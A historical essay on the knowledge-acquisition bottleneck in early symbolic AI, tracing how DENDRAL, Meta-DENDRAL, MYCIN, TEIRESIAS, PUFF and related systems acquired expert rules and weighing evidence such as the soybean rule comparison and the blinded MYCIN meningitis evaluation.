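# The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in early symbolic AI

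## Knowledge bases, frames and the claim of a bottleneck

The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck is the difficulty of putting human knowledge into a form a computer program can reason with, quickly and correctly enough to make the program useful. The phrase comes from symbolic artificial intelligence, in which researchers write facts and rules explicitly instead of having a program extract patterns from data. From the mid-1960s, these researchers built programs to identify molecules, diagnose infections, configure computers and, in the most ambitious case, reason with common sense. In nearly all of them, somebody had to write the knowledge by hand. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on several of the early projects, argued in the late 1970s that this handwork was what held the field back. Other problems can also limit such programs, and telling them apart takes some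 care.

### What a hand-built knowledge base looks like

A knowledge base is the store of facts and rules that a program reasons from. It is separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that draws conclusions. Early programmers did not make this separation. DENDRAL, a Stanford program begun in 1965, works out the structure of organic molecules. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in the chapter *Knowledge Engineering*, recall that in its earliest version a function named WEIGHT returned 12, the atomic weight of carbon, when it received the letter C. Adding a new element or isotope meant rewriting the function. Once the programmers moved such facts into simple data tables, adding one became trivial, and the idea of a separate knowledge base grew out of changes like this.

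An expert system is a program that uses a knowledge base to do a specialist's task. Its builders write the knowledge base in a formal notation, called a knowledge representation. The two most common representations in this period were rules and frames.

A production rule is an IF-THEN statement, sometimes with a number for how strongly the conclusion follows. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advises physicians on blood infections and meningitis, holds its medical knowledge in this form. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, printed Rule 85 as a specimen. In slightly plainer words it runs:

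```
IF    1) the culture came from the patient's blood, and
      2) the organism is gram-negative, and
      3) the organism is rod-shaped, and
      4) the patient is a compromised host,
THEN  conclude, with certainty 0.6, that the organism
      is Pseudomonas aeruginosa.
```

"Gram-negative" is one of the two main results of a staining test for bacteria, and a "compromised host" is a patient with weakened defences against infection. The expert who supplied the rule gave it a confidence of 0.6.

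MYCIN's inference engine works backwards from a question to the evidence, a method called backward chaining. Suppose a physician has entered a blood culture that contains gram-negative rods. The engine's goal is to identify the organism, so it finds the rules whose THEN part concludes something about identity, including Rule 85, and tests their conditions one at a time. The data on file satisfy conditions 1 to 3 of Rule 85. If nothing on file settles condition 4, that condition becomes a new goal, and the engine tries the rules for deciding whether a patient is a compromised host. If those rules establish that the patient is one, MYCIN records *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with a strength that reflects the 0.6. If any condition is false, Rule 85 contributes nothing.

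Other rules support different conclusions. In a consultation that Feigenbaum reproduced, Rule 37 assigned a certainty of 0.8 to a different group of bacteria and only 0.1 to *Pseudomonas*. One of its conditions concerned the organism's response to oxygen, which the engine had inferred from Rule 27 with a certainty of 0.8. MYCIN keeps every line of reasoning whose certainty stays above a threshold and accumulates the certainties along each one. Feigenbaum admitted that the arithmetic was ad hoc, but he cared more that physicians could follow it than that it was rigorous.

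Rules suit judgments like these but are clumsier for plain description, and many builders turned to frames for that. A frame is a record that describes a thing, a situation or a kind of thing using named slots. Minsky (1974) proposed the idea in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, as a theory of human thought as much as a programming device. He mainly emphasized that slots normally come already filled, with values he called defaults. Someone who hears that John kicked the ball imagines a ball of a particular size, colour and weight, but readily revises those details when better information arrives.

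Roberts and Goldstein (1977), in *The FRL Manual*, turned the idea into a working notation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Here are two small frames in a simplified version of their layout, with an elephant as the example:

```
ELEPHANT
    a kind of:   MAMMAL
    colour:      default grey
    legs:        default 4

CLARA
    a kind of:   ELEPHANT
    legs:        value 3
```

To find Clara's colour, the lookup procedure searches Clara's own frame, finds nothing under colour, follows the "a kind of" link up to ELEPHANT and returns grey. To find how many legs Clara has, it reads the 3 in Clara's own frame and stops, so it never reaches the general figure of 4. Because the search stops early, an exception can be recorded without amending the entry for elephants. Stopping early is a design choice, and FRL also offers a lookup that searches the whole chain of frames for firm values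 before it considers any default. If somebody had entered a firm colour of brown under MAMMAL, the ordinary procedure would still return grey for Clara and the alternative would return brown, so what a knowledge base contains depends partly on the engine that reads it.

### Feigenbaum's argument

Goldstein and Roberts also used FRL to build a program that schedules the activities of a working group. In *NUDGE, a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Program* (1977), they called it an experiment in "knowledge-based, rather than power-based" AI. Researchers used "power" to mean clever general methods of inference. Feigenbaum's argument starts from the same contrast between knowledge and power.

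On this view, a program's performance comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only very secondarily from the generality or strength of its inference method. The model is human expertise, which is also specialized, so a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. The view was fairly new. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1967 the standard reaction to DENDRAL was to say that it sounded like good chemistry and ask what it had to do with AI.

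DENDRAL supplied the main evidence. When it worked from instrument data, its results rivalled those of human experts only for the few families of molecules on which chemists had given it specialist knowledge. In one hard case, its knowledge of mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies a molecule from the fragments it breaks into, would alone have left over 1.25 million candidate structures. After the programmers added a simple theory of a second instrument, the nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, only the correct structure remained. Feigenbaum wrote that such effects appeared dozens of times.

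This is good evidence, though less one-sided than Feigenbaum made it out to be. The second instrument brought new measurements along with the new theory, so the theory cannot explain the whole improvement. DENDRAL also had no human rival at working out the possible structures under given constraints without instrument data. That ability rested on an algorithm that provably generates every legal structure exactly once, which looks more like power than knowledge.

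Feigenbaum held that most of what an expert brings to a problem is good guesses and good practice. He thought much of this knowledge was private because experts are unable to state it, not because they hide it, since an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". He argued that this is why doctoral training and the medical internship take the form of an apprenticeship. This is usually called tacit knowledge. If the textbooks do not contain it, a programmer cannot simply copy it out of them.

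A knowledge engineer has to question experts and write what they know in the formal notation. The term has a half-joking origin. In 1968 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, called the work on DENDRAL "epistemological engineering", which Feigenbaum shortened to the more pronounceable "knowledge engineering". In Feigenbaum's description, the engineer works intensively with one expert, builds an early version of the program, runs it on many specific problems, and changes the entries, and if necessary the program, when gaps appear.

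The final claim is that acquiring knowledge this way is too slow. Feigenbaum made it in 1977, almost in passing, while explaining the origin of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned chemists' rules from data. He wrote that one reason for building it was the recognition that acquiring knowledge was "the bottleneck problem" in building useful programs.

This step has the weakest support of any part of the argument in the 1977 paper. Feigenbaum gave no figures showing that acquisition was slow. He reported that the 55 rules of PUFF, a program that interprets lung tests, took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, which suggests the opposite. Acquisition is also missing from the paper's closing list of problems that knowledge engineers faced, which includes inadequate hardware, the difficulty of getting systems to users, the lack of reusable software, the shortage of trained engineers, and funding.

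Feigenbaum was blunter in a 1980 paper on knowledge engineering, where he called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck of artificial intelligence. He also named four other problems: hardware, methods that did not accumulate from one project to the next, too few knowledge engineers, and a funding gap after a system's first success. The shortage of engineers complicates this claim because it is hard to separate from the bottleneck itself. If twice as many trained people would have cleared the backlog, the problem was a shortage of labour rather than any special difficulty in writing down expert knowledge.

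The idea was older than either paper. Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote that the bottleneck was already obvious from early work on DENDRAL, and cited a 1970 publication.

### Five kinds of work

Knowledge acquisition involves several tasks, each of which can fail separately. One is elicitation, or getting people to state what they know. Another is deciding which concepts to use, which must happen before most of the knowledge base can be written. Buchanan and Shortliffe considered this the most difficult part. The engineer knows far less about the subject than the expert does, and the vocabulary an expert uses with a novice is probably inadequate for solving hard problems. Once the engineer and the expert agree on a framework for discussing the subject, they can add entries fairly quickly.

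Encoding is writing the stated knowledge in the formal notation. It looks easy in a surviving example from the 1974 version of MYCIN. The user types a rule in near-English, and the program translates it into its internal form and prints it back for approval. The user typed four conditions and got back five, because MYCIN stores the stain and the shape in "gram negative rod" as separate attributes.

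Checking against cases took much longer. The MYCIN group worked in a loop. The expert proposed a change, the engineer made it and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken, and the expert then tried new cases until another problem turned up. Buchanan and Shortliffe counted the slowness of this loop among the key problems in building an expert system. The remaining kind of work, upkeep, is correcting and extending the knowledge base once it is in use.

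By its own account, however, the MYCIN group spent much of its time in the early years changing the program's code rather than doing these jobs. The experts kept suggesting new kinds of knowledge that the program could not handle, or could not handle efficiently. The group had also assumed that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others or learning how the engine would use it. But some experts could set a certainty number only by comparing the new rule with similar ones, and some needed to understand how the engine would apply it. Buchanan and Shortliffe concluded that they had underestimated the intellectual effort of building a good knowledge base and how much an expert has to know about the whole system.

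### When is acquisition the binding constraint?

If knowledge acquisition was what limited these systems, a system should do well where entries are present and badly where they are missing, and making entries easier to write should make it more useful. DENDRAL's record with its families of molecules fits the first prediction but does not show whether easier entry would have helped. Uneven coverage is also weak evidence on its own, because entries can be missing for reasons unrelated to the labour of writing them.

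The notation may have no place for what an expert says. Fikes and Kehler (1985), in *The Role of Frame-Based Representation in Reasoning*, judged production rules inadequate for defining terms and for describing objects and the fixed relations among them. Frames do those things well but provide no direct way to declare how the program should use the knowledge they hold, which is why builders began to combine the two. Defaults cause a further problem. Brachman (1985), in *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, pointed out that if any property can have exceptions, the notation can no longer express composite descriptions, whose meaning depends on their parts and how the parts fit together. If an elephant like Clara can be an exception to having four legs, every other entry in the ELEPHANT frame can have exceptions too, and the frame then lists what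 is typical of elephants without defining what counts as one. More hours with a zoologist would not fix that. The problem shows up when an expert states something clearly and the engineer has no way to represent it.

Inference is another possible limit. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argued that the more a notation can express, the harder it becomes to compute what follows from the entries. They thought no single language was best, though some struck a better balance than others, and they found surprising computational difficulty even in simple frame notations. When inference is the limit, the system has all the entries it needs but still can't reach the conclusion in a useful time, and adding more entries could slow it further.

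Practical use posed another problem. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that systems like MYCIN focus narrowly on a single task, and that their explicit entries often leave out the limits of the knowledge they contain. A physician with a case just outside MYCIN's range may have no way to tell. Feigenbaum knew that correct answers were not enough, and asserted that users would not have accepted MYCIN at all if it could not explain its reasoning. A system limited in these ways can pass its tests and still go unused, and writing rules faster would not fix that.

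## DENDRAL and learning chemists' rules from data

DENDRAL is the oldest of these systems, and the idea of a bottleneck came largely out of work on it. The Stanford group behind it made an early attempt to get around the problem by writing a second program that worked out rules from data, so that chemists would not have to state them.

### From a spectrum to a structure

A chemist can usually establish how many atoms of each element a molecule of an unknown compound contains, but finding out how those atoms connect is harder. A mass spectrometer breaks the molecule into pieces and records their masses, typically as about 250 data points. DENDRAL takes these data, along with nuclear magnetic resonance readings and anything else the chemist knows, and returns a ranked list of plausible structures. It represents each structure as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links.

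Feigenbaum described the method as plan, generate and test. Planning rules find patterns in the data that point to a particular group of atoms, which becomes a constraint. The generator then builds every structure that satisfies the constraints. The testing stage predicts each candidate's spectrum, compares it with the measured one, discards poor matches and ranks the rest.

A toy example shows how DENDRAL's stages divide the work. Four carbon atoms, eleven hydrogens and one nitrogen can form eight structures. When the nitrogen sits at the end of a carbon chain, the molecule tends to break one bond further in, leaving a fragment of mass 30. If the tallest peak in the spectrum is at 30, a planning rule can require that fragment, which only two of the eight structures contain. The generator treats the fragment as a single large atom, so it has fewer pieces to combine, and the testing stage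 predicts two spectra instead of eight. In real problems the saving was much larger. The program typically used only about 25 of the 250 data points, because it used the data mainly to check answers it had already proposed.

### Too much knowledge for the program

From 1965 the group worked with chemists at the Stanford Mass Spectrometry Laboratory, who explained how particular kinds of molecules break up. At first, programmers wrote much of this knowledge directly into the code. Feigenbaum recalled that by about 1967 new knowledge was accumulating so fast that the program was in danger of ossifying, because each addition made the next change harder.

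The group responded by moving the knowledge into rules. The IF part of a DENDRAL rule describes a configuration of atoms, and the THEN part gives the bonds that break, with a probability. Over the next nine years the program needed only one major reprogramming, a new generator for molecules with rings. Chemists themselves made most of the later additions to the knowledge base, which Feigenbaum attributed to a notation close to the diagrams they already thought in. Adding a new instrument meant writing rules about its effects on the same molecular graphs.

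The crisis of 1967 arose because chemists were supplying knowledge faster than DENDRAL's structure could accommodate it. A better representation solved the problem.

Even so, DENDRAL's coverage stayed narrow. It rivalled experts only on the few families of molecules that its chemist collaborators happened to study. On those, it was much faster than the experts and usually more accurate. Feigenbaum based this claim on thousands of runs and 25 papers in chemistry journals, though he gave no scores. Chemists at Stanford, at other universities and in industry were using the program every day, so neither the inference engine nor the setting seems to have been the main limit. If chemists could add rules themselves, encoding was not the main limit either. The remaining problem was finding the rules for each new family, and for some families no chemist had worked them out yet.

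### Meta-DENDRAL

Interviewing cannot solve that last difficulty, and Meta-DENDRAL was most useful there. The program infers rules of the kind DENDRAL uses from the spectra of molecules whose structure is already known. It works in three stages, each with its own subprogram.

INTSUM interprets every data point in every spectrum as a possible break in the molecule that produced it, then adds up the evidence for each kind of break across all the spectra. The results at this stage are very specific, more like a list of events than a theory.

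RULEGEN looks for generalizations by starting from the most general rule possible, in effect "anything breaks off from anything", and adding detail step by step. In the toy example, it might first require that one of the atoms at the break be carbon, and then that this carbon be attached to a nitrogen. It abandons a line of search when no evidence supports the rules there, and stops refining a rule once it covers too few of the molecules. Another check catches rules that are still too general.

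RULEMOD refines RULEGEN's rules. RULEGEN uses only positive evidence, so some of its rules also predict breaks that never happen. RULEMOD checks the rules against this negative evidence, removes redundant ones and merges those that rest on the same data. It then tries narrowing each rule to remove false predictions, and broadening it where that loses no correct ones.

In some tests Meta-DENDRAL recreated rules that the group had already obtained from its chemists. A harder test used a family of complex ringed molecules whose behaviour in the spectrometer chemists had not fully worked out. The program produced a set of rules for each subfamily. According to Feigenbaum, experts judged them excellent, and a major chemistry journal published them in 1976. He does not report how well the rules predicted spectra the program had never seen, so his evidence for their quality is expert opinion and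 the journal's acceptance.

People still did much of the work. They fixed the form of a rule in advance, since Meta-DENDRAL could only search among rules that DENDRAL's notation allowed. They supplied the vocabulary of atoms and bonds it used to describe a molecule. They also chose which molecules' spectra to give it, and could add constraints that pushed the rules toward the kind they preferred. Buchanan and Shortliffe considered settling the concepts the hardest part of the work, and that was finished before the program started, mostly by chemists a century earlier.

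### Stated rules against learned rules

Meta-DENDRAL showed that a program could learn good rules, but not whether they were better than the rules experts would have stated. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky, at the University of Illinois, directly compared learned rules with experts' rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. The rules used information a grower can report without a microscope, such as the time of year, the rainfall and the state of the leaves.

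They built one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis. For the other set, they gave a learning program called AQ11 290 cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. They tested both sets on 340 further cases. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, reported the results in 1983 for PLANT/ds, the advisory program that used both sets of rules:

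| | Rules stated by experts | Rules learned from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis offered | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The top row is the source of the often-quoted 72% against 98%. It means that the stated rules ranked the wrong disease first, or none at all, in about 96 of the 340 cases, and the learned rules in about 8. (The 1983 article describes 17 diseases and 41 descriptors, while a public copy of the 1980 data has 15 and 35, so the two accounts may differ in detail.)

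The second row, which is less often quoted, shows that the experts' rules nearly always included the right disease in their list. They ordered the list badly, but the order depended heavily on arithmetic the researchers had chosen.

Each stated rule separates significant signs from confirmatory ones. The program averages the scores within each group, then weights the significant average by 0.8 and the confirmatory average by 0.2. For example, a plant seen in August with abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface, and normal rainfall and temperature meets all three significant conditions for powdery mildew and one of the two confirmatory ones, which gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew grows on the lower surface, so the plant fails the most telling condition for that disease. But it meets the other six of that rule's seven significant conditions, many of them unremarkable,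 such as a normal stem, so downy mildew scores 0.79. The program offers every disease within 0.2 of the top score, so it offers both.

An expert would probably not let six ordinary signs make up for one decisive failure, but the averaging allows this. The researchers also assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Much of the gap in the top row may therefore come from encoding the experts' knowledge badly, rather than from the experts' inability to state it.

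The learned rules had a different advantage, because AQ11 searched for whatever combination of signs separated one disease from the others in its collection. One of its two alternative conditions for purple seed stain requires only that the leaves are normal, the seeds are abnormal and the seed size is normal, with no mention of a stain. Presumably that was enough because no other disease on the list met those conditions. The rule is good for choosing from a fixed list, but it describes purple seed stain poorly and could easily fail if somebody added another seed disease.

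### Doubts about the comparison

Later work weakened the result. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, pointed out that AQ11 had also received prior knowledge from experts. On their reading, the study compared expert knowledge plus learning with expert knowledge alone. Uhrik (1982), in *PLANT/ds Revisited*, found that the program handled incomplete data improperly for both sets of rules. Michalski and colleagues also chose the scoring formulas and cut-off points by experiment, separately for each set, which may have inflated the results for both.

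The data also had problems. In *Soybean data explanation*, Bloedorn (1992) passed on the notes of Marion Edwards, a researcher in Britain who had tried to reproduce the study's results from the public copy of the data. She failed even for simple rules, and suspected that the copy was not the original data. It recorded a normal stem in 144 cases where the plant had fallen over. The experts' rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases of that disease in the copy had above-normal rainfall. In another file, which she obtained from Michalski, 16 of 17 cases had normal or higher rainfall. It looks as if someone reversed an inequality sign, but nobody can now tell whether it was the expert, the researchers or a typist. For a leaf disease, the experts' rule and the learned rule contradicted each other about rainfall. One file supported the learned rule and the other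 supported the experts' rule.

This makes the 26-point gap poor evidence of how much experts can put into words, but it doesn't show that the learned rules were worse.

In a small test that used no prior knowledge from experts, Ben-David and Mandel asked business students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers on four qualities, and then to write down the rules they had used. Only 14 students finished both parts. The researchers trained several learning methods on 70% of each student's grades, and used the rest to test both the methods and the student's own rules. The average squared error was 1.27 for the stated rules, 0.55 for a method that learned from stored examples, 0.53 for ordinary regression and 0.32 for a neural network. The neural network was more accurate than the student's own rules in all 14 cases.

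The participants were students rather than experts, and they had no chance to revise their rules after seeing the mistakes, as engineers normally do to improve an expert system. Still, unlike the soybean study, this test isolated how well people could describe their own decisions. The students had made those decisions shortly before, about something familiar, yet a plain regression predicted them better than the students' rules did. This fits Feigenbaum's view that people know more than they can state. Most students graded the lecturers in under 20 minutes but needed more than an hour to write an average of 13 rules.

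### The price of cases

Learning from examples is therefore easier for experts, who judge each case instead of explaining how they judge. But someone has to collect the cases, describe them in the same terms and label each one correctly. Chemists could be sure of their labels because they could put compounds of known structure into the spectrometer. The soybean researchers had to rely on pathologists' diagnoses, so their program could learn to imitate the pathologists but not to correct them.

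Many fields had no comparable data. To learn MYCIN's Rule 85 from examples, a program would need records of many patients with weakened defences and the right kind of bacteria in their blood, along with the laboratory's eventual identification of the organism, all in the same vocabulary. Few hospitals of the 1970s could have supplied these. The problem is worse for rare diseases, which may never produce enough cases. Nobody keeps case files for everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a dropped glass may break.

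Good cases also help people who write rules by hand. The builders of PUFF, the lung-test program, worked from 100 cases chosen to span the different kinds of lung disease. Feigenbaum reported that on 150 new cases the program agreed with the expert about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly the team defined a match. Writing the rules had also taken little of the expert's time. Some of the speed and accuracy credited to learning programs may have come from well-chosen cases, which were scarce in most of the fields that expert-system builders went on to tackle. Without them, builders had to keep questioning experts or, much later, look for rules in text and language models.

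## MYCIN and tools for entering medical rules

MYCIN's builders had to get its rules from physicians because no hospital could give them a file of cases like the chemists' spectra. The knowledge base grew through the 1970s and held about 500 rules by 1980. In *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, their retrospective on the project, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) admitted that the work was slow and sometimes undid earlier progress.

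### Rules from difficult patients

Before turning to rules, the group tried a semantic network, a web of concepts joined by labelled links, because an earlier program had used one to converse about the geography of South America. Infectious disease lacks the tidy hierarchy of geography, and the group struggled to turn even a page or two of a medical textbook into a network.

A bigger difficulty was that the physicians who supplied the early knowledge, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, were not used to analyzing their own reasoning. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter of the 1984 book, it was "totally useless" to ask them for everything they knew. Talking through particular patients worked much better. The engineers chose a difficult case, pressed the physicians to justify each question and decision, and wrote down each inference as a rule small enough for a physician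 to read and criticize without learning to program. The physicians could then run the program and see how their rules combined.

Once MYCIN has a list of likely organisms, it has to find drugs that cover all of them without harming the patient, which means comparing many possible combinations. The physicians could explain how they chose drugs, but the group could not express this search as rules, so it wrote ordinary code. As a result, MYCIN could not justify its choice of drugs the way it justified a diagnosis. A few years later William Clancey, a member of the group, rewrote this part so that an algorithm proposes treatments and rules judge them.

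### A session with TEIRESIAS

Once the concepts were settled, the slowest part of building MYCIN was repeatedly changing a rule, rerunning old cases and finding the next mistake. Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS so that the expert could do this without an engineer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints a complete session from December 1975, in which Davis played the expert. He had created the fault to be fixed by deleting a rule from MYCIN beforehand.

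MYCIN had concluded that a patient's blood infection probably came from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and said that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS offered to guide the search for the fault and began with the wrong answer. It displayed Rule 184, which had produced it:

```
IF    1) the category of the organism is not known, and
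      2) the organism is gram-negative, and
      3) the organism is rod-shaped, and
      4) the organism can grow with or without oxygen,
THEN  conclude, with certainty 0.3, that the organism
      is Pseudomonas aeruginosa.
```

The expert confirmed that the rule was correct but said it should not have applied here, because condition 1 should have been false. MYCIN should have concluded that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria that includes *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* but not *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have reached that conclusion and marked the condition on which each had failed. One applied only if the result of the staining test was unknown, and the other only if the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The expert agreed that both rules were correct and that both should have failed. The remaining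 possibility was a missing rule, so TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for one that would classify this organism as a member of the Enterobacteriaceae.

Davis thought this narrowing was the main benefit. It is much easier to look at one mistake, with all the facts and rules behind it, and say what knowledge would have prevented it than to answer a question like "What should I know about the patient?"

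The expert typed two conditions in English: the infection was primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere in the body), and the culture came from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS looks up which of MYCIN's concepts each word might refer to, builds every reading that fits, and scores them, all without a grammar. It turned the two lines into four conditions, none of them quite right, partly because the word "infection" also occurs in the description of a different attribute. The expert corrected the result with a few short commands, but deleted the wrong condition by mistake and had to restore it.

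### What the program expected to hear

TEIRESIAS then suggested that something was missing from the new rule. Most rules about an organism's category that mention the site of the culture and the type of infection, it reported, also mention how the organism entered the body. It offered to add a condition on this, and proposed the gut. The expert accepted, and the finished rule read:

```
IF    1) the infection is primary bacteremia, and
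      2) the culture came from a normally sterile site, and
      3) the organism entered through the gut,
THEN  conclude, with certainty 0.8, that the organism
      belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.
```

The suggestion came from a rule model, a summary that TEIRESIAS compiles from existing rules on the same topic. The model lists the attributes that usually appear in those rules and the ones that tend to appear together, with a number for the strength of each pattern. TEIRESIAS also uses the model earlier, to choose between readings of the expert's English. In Davis's phrase, it "tends to 'hear what it expects to hear'", because it gives more weight to how well a reading fits the model than to the words themselves.

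TEIRESIAS prompted the expert to explain why the rule was needed, stored the answer with the rule, and reran the case. All three mistakes were gone. Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule, which needed the organism's category, now produced *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

The session is impressive for 1975, but it makes the method look better than it was. One new rule was enough because Davis had removed exactly one. TEIRESIAS based its suggestion on a model that summarized only six rules, and the pattern that prompted the suggestion had a strength of 1.23, compared with 4.73 for the strongest pattern in the model. Davis acknowledged that some patterns might be accidental. TEIRESIAS also took the gut as a condition from this patient's record, which guaranteed that the rule would work for this patient, but the right condition might have been broader. An expert who accepts such suggestions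 too readily will gradually fill the knowledge base with rules that resemble the old ones, including any flaws. Davis wrote that if the existing rules are wrong or unrepresentative, the system may continue "stubbornly down the wrong path".

TEIRESIAS could also list the topics on which MYCIN had the fewest rules and ask the expert to add more. For example, it would report that only two rules could identify an organism as enterococcus. But two rules may be enough for one topic when another needs a hundred, and Davis saw no easy way for a program to determine from its own contents how many a topic needed. The group faced a similar problem when it counted how often each rule succeeded and found that some never did. A few of these contained copying errors, but others covered rare conditions that did not occur in the test cases, and *Knowledge Engineering* notes that much expertise lies in rules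 of that kind.

Davis thought the method was best suited to the later stages of building a knowledge base, when only one or two rules may be missing. In the early stages, whole areas are blank and the program has no rules from which to form expectations. The specialists who worked on MYCIN never routinely used the complete TEIRESIAS program. The group still considered the experiment highly successful and reused much of its code, but conceded that tools for the engineer had been easier to build than tools for the expert. TEIRESIAS made it easier to find a gap and write a rule to fill it, but it did not help with choosing the concepts or changing MYCIN's code.

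### PUFF and the emptied shell

MYCIN kept its medical knowledge separate from its inference engine, so the group could replace the infectious-disease rules with rules for another subject. A system without its subject rules is called a shell, and this one became EMYCIN. Its first nonmedical knowledge base diagnosed faults in the wiring of a horn.

EMYCIN automated some of the checking that engineers had done by eye. When somebody enters a rule, it corrects the spelling of known terms, verifies that each value is legal for its attribute, and prompts for a description of any term it does not recognize. It also compares the rule with others on the same topic. If two rules have identical conditions but conflicting conclusions, it reports a contradiction. If two rules draw the same conclusion and one has all the conditions of the other plus some extra ones, it reports the overlap, because the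 program would otherwise count much the same evidence twice.

PUFF, the lung-test program, was an early product of the shell, and Feigenbaum used it to show how little time knowledge engineering had come to require. Its 55 rules took less than 10 person-weeks of the engineers' time and at most 50 hours of the expert's. Per rule, that is about a day for an engineer and under an hour for the expert.

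The system took little effort to build partly because its task was narrow. A patient breathes into a tube, an instrument measures the volume and flow of air, and the program determines whether the lungs are normal and, if not, the type and severity of disease. Most of the inputs are numbers from the instrument, so the builders did not have to settle how a physician should describe a rash or a headache. For example, one rule concludes with certainty 0.9 that the patient has emphysema if four conditions hold: the airways are at least mildly obstructed, gas passes poorly from the lungs into the blood, total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted figure, and the share of air left after breathing out is at least 10 points above prediction. The shell supplied the inference engine, so the engineers did not have to write a program from scratch. They also had 100 well-chosen cases from which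 to draw the rules.

Even so, the gaps and inconsistencies that testing exposed sometimes surprised or frustrated the expert. The 90% to 100% agreement on the 150 new cases also needs careful interpretation, because the more generous scoring method accepted a diagnosis within one degree of severity of the expert's. This agreement measures how well the program imitates a physician, which is a reasonable test when the job is to draft the physician's report.

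PUFF went into daily use at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. A lung specialist reviewed each report and signed more than 85% of them without change, and most of the rest needed only small edits. The laboratory already had to write an interpretation of every test, so PUFF shortened an existing task.

With a shell, someone still has to decide which concepts a new subject needs, which is the hardest part of knowledge acquisition. ROGET, an experimental program from 1983, took experts through questions about these concepts before they wrote any rules. It contained no knowledge of their subject, only information about how other knowledge bases were organized. For example, evidence often divides into "hard" results from instruments and "soft" reports from people, so ROGET could prompt experts for the available evidence of each kind. The MYCIN group considered it an important step but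 thought that much more remained to be done.

### Forms for cancer treatment plans

Rules were easier to check in ONCOCIN, the group's next large medical program. It advised physicians who were treating cancer patients according to a protocol, a written plan that sets out which drugs to give, in what doses and when, and how to adjust them if the patient reacts badly. Because the protocol specified these decisions in advance, ONCOCIN's rules reached their conclusions with full certainty. Each rule was also labeled with the context in which it applied.

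These two features made it practical for a program to look for conflicting, redundant and missing rules without running any cases. MYCIN's rules were much harder to check this way. If one rule gives a conclusion a certainty of 0.3 and another gives it 0.8 on different evidence, both may be right. Davis observed that it is unclear what would count as an inconsistency.

In 1987 Mark Musen and colleagues at Stanford described OPAL, a program that let cancer specialists enter treatment plans themselves. The specialists filled in on-screen forms, for instance to name the drugs in a combination or to say how much to cut a dose when the blood count falls. OPAL translated the entries into ONCOCIN's notation without showing the specialists any rules.

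Like TEIRESIAS, OPAL relies on expectations about what the expert will say, but people supplied OPAL's expectations. The builders had studied cancer treatment plans, identified the parts that they all share, and designed the forms around them. This let the specialists work alone, but it also limited OPAL to cancer treatment plans. To enter knowledge about meningitis this way, somebody would first have had to build a model of how physicians diagnose it and design new forms around that model. OPAL therefore moved the engineers' work to the beginning, where they had to do it only once. This suits a field with many similar plans and frequent new ones, but not a field that needs a single knowledge base.

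### How good was MYCIN's advice?

If knowledge acquisition limited MYCIN, its knowledge should have been inadequate for its task. The best test of this is *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a blinded comparison of MYCIN with physicians. An earlier evaluation on blood infections had produced encouraging results, but the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment.

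For the new study, a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules on meningitis chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers wrote a summary of each patient's condition before treatment, ran MYCIN on it, and gave the same summary to five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. None of the eight had worked on MYCIN. They could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. With MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

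Eight outside specialists who had published on meningitis then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
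|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patient received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating, though it beat the top specialist by only two ratings out of 80. A statistical test showed that the prescribers differed from one another, but their scores ranged from 30% to 65%, so the test does not show that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist, and ten cases are too few to settle that question. The results do support the conclusion that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists for this disease.

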